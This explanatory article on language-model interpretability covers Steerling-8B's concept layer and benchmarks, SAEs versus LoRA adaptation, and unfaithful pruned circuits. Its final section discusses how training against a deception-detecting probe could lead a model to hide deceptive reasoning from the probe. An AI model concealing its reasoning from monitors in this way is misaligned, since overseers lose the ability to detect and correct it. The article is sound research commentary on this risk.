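Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, is much larger than the other models built this way. It applies the constraint at only one point, between the last transformer layer and the output. The transformer is dense and fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of strictly one after another. The approach builds on concept bottleneck models, which make predictions from a list of concepts that people named in advance.

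Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the concept layer splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,700 labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active at a time.

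The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible token is the sum of contributions from each active concept and from the remainder. For part of an answer about putting all one's savings into a single stock, the largest contributions came from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". "Small Number Representations" was also among the top five.

Because the concepts have names before training begins, nobody has to label them afterwards. The labels come from an automated process:

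1. A language model wrote descriptive tags for 44 million short passages, giving about 14 million different tags.
2. Guide Labs grouped similar tags, removed incoherent groups and had a language model name the rest.
3. A smaller model learned to recognise the named concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages, containing 1.5 trillion tokens.

In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted each concept's most typical words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The labels on individual passages are less reliable, and a language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average.

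A label applies to a whole passage, so the training loss only requires the concept to be active somewhere in it. If the model gives a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 at three tokens, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. Other losses train the unlabelled concepts to capture information the labelled ones miss, and penalize overlap between the two groups. For part of training, the model receives the correct labelled concepts instead of its own predictions, which makes it harder for the model to encode other information in them.

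### How Steerling-8B compares with other models

Steerling-8B trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, using about 7.6 × 10²² operations. Guide Labs says that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are some of the company's figures, in per cent:

| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Average of seven tests |
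|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The claim is roughly true of the average score. The other six models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B is 11% below that. It beats only the two weakest, Llama 2 and DeepSeek, and only because of its GSM8K score. Over the other six tests, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for Llama 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Its GSM8K score was only 14.0 before a final training stage that included a large set of mathematics texts. The other models' scores come from their developers, who may have tested them differently.

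These comparisons also can't isolate how much the concept layer worsens performance, because the models differ in their data, their compute and often their basic design. Guide Labs made a better comparison, between models with and without the layer, on a smaller scale. The layer caused little change in how quickly the loss falls with compute. However, the largest of these runs used about 250 times less compute than Steerling-8B, whose loss was 0.11 nats higher than predicted from the small models. This evidence suggests that the layer worsens performance only modestly, but the effect hasn't been measured at full size.

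The layer makes up only about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Because it is a small addition, it explains much less than a model that is sparse throughout. It shows what the final activation contains but not how the layers below produced it.

### Whether the labelled concepts carry the computation

The main objection to Steerling-8B is that its labelled concepts may describe a prediction without producing it. The remainder, ε, is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts add up to h whatever k and u contain. If a token's score is 3, a useful set of concepts might contribute 2.5 and the remainder 0.5, while a random set might contribute −4 and the remainder 7. Both decompositions are exact, so exactness is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

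The size of the remainder's contribution is more informative. In the release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company reported that the concepts supply over 84% of the total contribution to token scores, and the later paper gives 87.6%. This measure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts. If labelled concepts contributed 1, unlabelled ones 7 and the remainder 1, the score would be 89%, although labelled concepts supplied only a ninth of the total.

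It also sums the absolute values of the contributions. If the labelled concepts contributed 5, the unlabelled ones −5 and the remainder 1, the labelled and unlabelled concepts would together get 91% of the credit, even though they would cancel out and the remainder would supply the whole score.

Removing the remainder avoids the problem with signs. According to Guide Labs, removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is better evidence that the concepts carry most of the information. In a smaller experiment, a model trained without any remainder did clearly worse, scoring about 31% on HellaSwag compared with 36% for a model trained with one. Removing the remainder still doesn't separate the labelled concepts from the unlabelled ones. A direct test of the labels would remove only the labelled concepts and measure how much worse the predictions become.

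Steering results from before the final training stage give the objection some support. Guide Labs added the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the activations in earlier layers. A language model rated the output from 0 to 2, once for how strongly it expressed the concept and once for its quality:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
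| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering expressed the concepts somewhat more strongly than prompting did, but it made the text much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers added the concepts' directions. If the earlier layers represented those concepts along the same directions, adding the directions should have had some effect. The earlier layers may use other directions, which the model converts only near the end.

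Guide Labs attributes the failures to the model never having seen such changes in training. In the final stage, it added four short phases that rewarded the model for activating the added concept and for producing words associated with it. This raised the concept score to 1.25, the quality score to 1.06 and their harmonic mean to 1.15. The extra training makes the concept layer more useful as a control, but the higher scores are weaker evidence about the model's ordinary computation, because the model was trained specifically to respond to the added directions.

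The company ran all of these tests itself. An independent test could fit the same kind of concept layer to the final activations of an ordinary finished model, using the same labels. If the labelled concepts mattered just as much in that model, most of the benefit would come from the labels and not from including the layer in training.

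## Whether interpretation has to come after training

A post-hoc SAE leaves the language model unchanged, while LoRA adapters and sparse training change the model to make it easier to explain. Researchers disagree about which approach is better, partly because the explanations are often about different models.

### Which model the explanation is about

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts are part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing one directly changes the output. Post-hoc methods instead apply outside tools to a model that is already trained.

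By this test an ordinary SAE is post-hoc. It computes its latents from the activation, but the model goes on using the activation itself, so changing a latent has no effect unless a researcher writes the change back into the model. If the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, the later layers do depend on the latents, but the resulting system is different from the original model and, as the GPT-4 result showed, much weaker.

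| System | Interpretable parts on the path? | Model it explains |
|---|---|---|
| SAE beside a frozen model | No | The original |
| Frozen model with the SAE left in | Yes | The original plus a lossy layer |
| LoRA-adapted model with its SAE | Yes | The adapted model plus the SAE |
| Model trained to be sparse | Yes | The sparse model |

Some systems pass information through interpretable parts but let other information bypass them. Gao, Meng and colleagues count these hybrids as intrinsically interpretable, with some loss of fidelity. Steerling-8B is a hybrid because the part of its representation that its concepts don't capture bypasses them. Adding an SAE's reconstruction error back during circuit tracing similarly lets information bypass the SAE's features.

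Researchers can interpret a model through its own components without training it specially for that. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons, which are already part of the model's computation, are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used them to trace circuits. But sparsity doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a clear meaning, even in models trained to be sparse.

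### An auditor with two explanations

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and an auditor has to explain why the model recommended refusing one. The auditor can attach an SAE to the frozen model or use a LoRA-adapted copy with the same SAE inserted. The table shows how much each component adds to the model's "refuse" score minus its "approve" score. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the contributions add up.

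| Component | Deployed model | Adapted copy |
|---|---|---|
| "Missed payments" latent | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| "Short employment" latent | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reconstruction error | 1.0 | – |
| Total lead for "refuse" | 3.0 | 2.8 |

With the frozen model, the auditor can say that the "missed payments" latent pushed the deployed model towards refusal. The auditor can check this by deleting the latent while keeping the reconstruction error, which should cut refusal's lead from 3.0 to 1.6.

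The auditor can't say that only these two latents mattered, because a third of the lead comes from the error, which might carry the applicant's postcode. The lack of a postcode latent doesn't rule this out. Takahashi and colleagues point out that when an SAE has no latent for a concept, it is hard to tell whether the SAE failed to find it or the model doesn't represent it.

The latents give a complete account of the adapted copy at this layer, since its later layers receive nothing else. But the deployed model produced the applicant's refusal. In this example, the adapters learned to reproduce the output without the information in the error by giving more weight to the two latents, so the two models reach almost the same answer for partly different reasons. If the auditor deletes both latents, the deployed model still favours refusal by 1.0, while the adapted copy favours neither answer.

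Part of the second explanation may still apply to the deployed model. If the adapters come only after the SAE, every latent has the same strength in both models, so the auditor knows what the SAE detected in the deployed model but not how that model's later layers used it. If adapters also come before the SAE, the latents' strengths may differ too.

The auditor can test whether the postcode matters by changing it in the application and running the deployed model again. This requires no SAE, but it doesn't show how the model uses the postcode. Alternatively, the bank could deploy the adapted model with its SAE, so that the explanation would be about the system making the decisions. That model would be less capable than the original, because the adapters Chen and colleagues trained recovered only part of the benchmark performance lost by inserting the SAE.

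### The case for leaving the model alone

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that the field is "to a first order" entirely about looking at the final network. He described the core goal as understanding what one finished model, or one checkpoint from its training, does and why. An explanation of a different model is only indirect evidence about the one people use. Leaving the weights alone also lets other researchers repeat a measurement on exactly the same system, which is Karvonen's main reason for objecting to LoRA adaptation.

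*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) provides experimental evidence that models can behave similarly but differ internally. It studies "model organisms", which are models trained to have some odd behaviour. Even among models that showed the same behaviour equally strongly, the training objective and data substantially affected how interpretable they were. A close match in outputs is therefore weak evidence that an adapted model works like the original. The study's results apply only indirectly to LoRA, however, because a short adaptation starts from the original weights and has less opportunity to change them.

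Guide Labs, the developer of Steerling-8B, argues that post-hoc methods have a problem that better SAEs won't solve. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it doesn't push a model to arrange its activations into units that people can name. Two equally accurate models can also yield contradictory explanations of the same answer. Post-hoc explanations are therefore not guaranteed to be correct, but a particular one may still be right, and researchers can test it by intervening in the original model. Gao, Meng and colleagues agree that interventions give stronger evidence about individual components, but note that many small causal effects are hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

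*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how a post-hoc method can go wrong, using a toy model that computes logical functions through a known circuit. Cross-layer transcoders could replace a calculation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step calculations. The output was right, but the explanation left out the intermediate steps. The training objective can therefore favour a false account, though a toy model can't show how often this happens in language models.

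### The case for changing the model

Chen and colleagues say their results challenge the assumption that better interpretability must come only from analyzing models after training. Anyone who splices in an SAE is already studying a changed model, and adapting that model brings its predictions closer to the original's. On this view, the adapted model is the more faithful of the two altered models. Their experiments support this view for predictions and, to a small extent, for activations at later layers, but not yet for circuits. The argument doesn't apply to researchers who add the reconstruction error back, because that restores the original model exactly.

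Adaptation can also reach the same loss as end-to-end SAE training in much less time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the whole model gives the optimiser more ways to reduce the loss, but they didn't test this hypothesis separately. Karvonen's short fine-tune of the SAE was slightly faster than adaptation.

Weight-sparse transformers have to be trained as new models, and they need far more compute than dense models of similar ability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who led the work at OpenAI, calls interpretable pretraining a downside that the team accepts because the approach produces very clean circuits.

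Guide Labs makes a more ambitious case for building interpretability into training. It sets five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable:

- **Nativeness.** The parts named in the explanation help to compute the output.
- **Agreement.** The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a set tolerance.
- **Validity.** Training has prepared the model for the altered states that the intervention creates.
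- **Interpretation.** The labels accurately describe the parts.
- **Coverage.** The parts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation states how much is left over.

Splicing an SAE's reconstructions into a frozen model fails the validity condition because the model was never trained on them. LoRA adaptation largely fixes this by training the model on those reconstructions. But Chen and colleagues didn't train on reconstructions with latents deleted or amplified, so an auditor who edits latents in the adapted model still puts it in a state it wasn't trained on.

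A model can also satisfy the three causal conditions while its labels mislead people. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The explanation would correctly predict what happens when someone changes the concept, but the label would not mention gender. In the loan example, the strength of the "missed payments" latent might depend partly on the postcode. The adapted copy's account would then include the postcode's effect under "missed payments", even though the contributions added up exactly.

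Guide Labs limits its claim to specific questions about an output and doesn't say that people can understand every neuron or attention head. It also argues that using the same concept library in every training run reduces the problem of contradictory explanations. A shared library gives the explanations a common vocabulary, but two models can still compute the same concepts differently in the layers below.

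### Whether training can produce a false appearance of clarity

Many AI safety researchers object to using interpretability tools in a training objective. Suppose a probe detects deceptive reasoning, and training penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty by ceasing to deceive, or by representing deception in a form that the probe misses. If the probe no longer fires after training, researchers can't tell from that alone which has happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". Researchers who object to it want to keep interpretability as a final test, which stops being informative once a model has trained on it.

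Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with them about language models, unless the tools become good enough to detect any problematic thought. Byrnes thinks a design that, unlike language models, stores beliefs and desires separately might avoid the most direct form of the problem. The training signal from the interpretability tool would then change the desires but not the beliefs that the tool reads.

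How much this worry applies to these methods depends on what their losses reward. LoRA adaptation minimises the KL divergence between two sets of predictions, and doesn't reward latents that look clear or harmless. If the adapters are only in layers after the SAE, training them can't affect the latents. The main risk is that the model gives the same answer for different reasons, as in the loan example.

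Sparse training raises the worry more directly because it rewards a form that people find easier to read. *Softmax Linear Units* gave an early warning that clearer neurons might be hiding other features. Steerling-8B goes further, since part of its loss rewards it for activating the right labelled concepts. A LessWrong post about its release raises the objection that concepts trained this way may have no causal effect on the model's decisions, but it offers no experiment.

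The most detailed evidence that a readable explanation can be wrong comes from weight-sparse transformers. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori trained small two-layer models of this kind on simple stories and used a pruning method close to OpenAI's to find circuits. One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second.

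The full model chose correctly 89% of the time on such sentences, and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. It must therefore have relied mostly on the first name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit with a low enough loss. Many of these circuits used only the second name, so they gave the wrong pronoun whenever the genders matched. They were small and accurate on the pruning examples, but they used a rule the full model didn't follow.

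Pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The circuit had about 30 nodes and an accuracy above 95%. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, but the nonsense circuit was still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. Pruning is done after training, so it can give a false explanation even of a model built for interpretability. Drori set the discarded nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fixed them at their average values, which Drori thinks may give more faithful circuits. A reply to the post proposes a stricter test, in which an optimiser searches for the set of discarded nodes that does the most damage when switched off.

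*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a 2026 position paper, argues that an explanation should predict behaviour on new kinds of input, chosen so that the supposed mechanism still works but shortcuts fail. The same-gender sentences are a good example of this check, which an auditor could apply to a frozen model, an adapted one or a sparse one.

Nanda describes the field as the study of finished networks, but defends research on using a model's internals in training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda argues that developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently. Training tends to favour the easiest solution, so a model will evade a probe only if that is easier than learning the intended behaviour. Nanda is more concerned about repeatedly retraining the probe during training,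 which could teach the model to avoid any representation that a probe can read. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test that critics want to protect.

One commenter replies that internals are different because developers who train on them may have no independent check left. Developers who train only on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning and, if that becomes unreliable, its activations. Nanda answers that there are many ways to read activations, and that breaking one need not break the others. Neither side has decisive experiments. One open question Nanda lists is whether, after training a model against a fixed probe, researchers could simply train a new probe that works.
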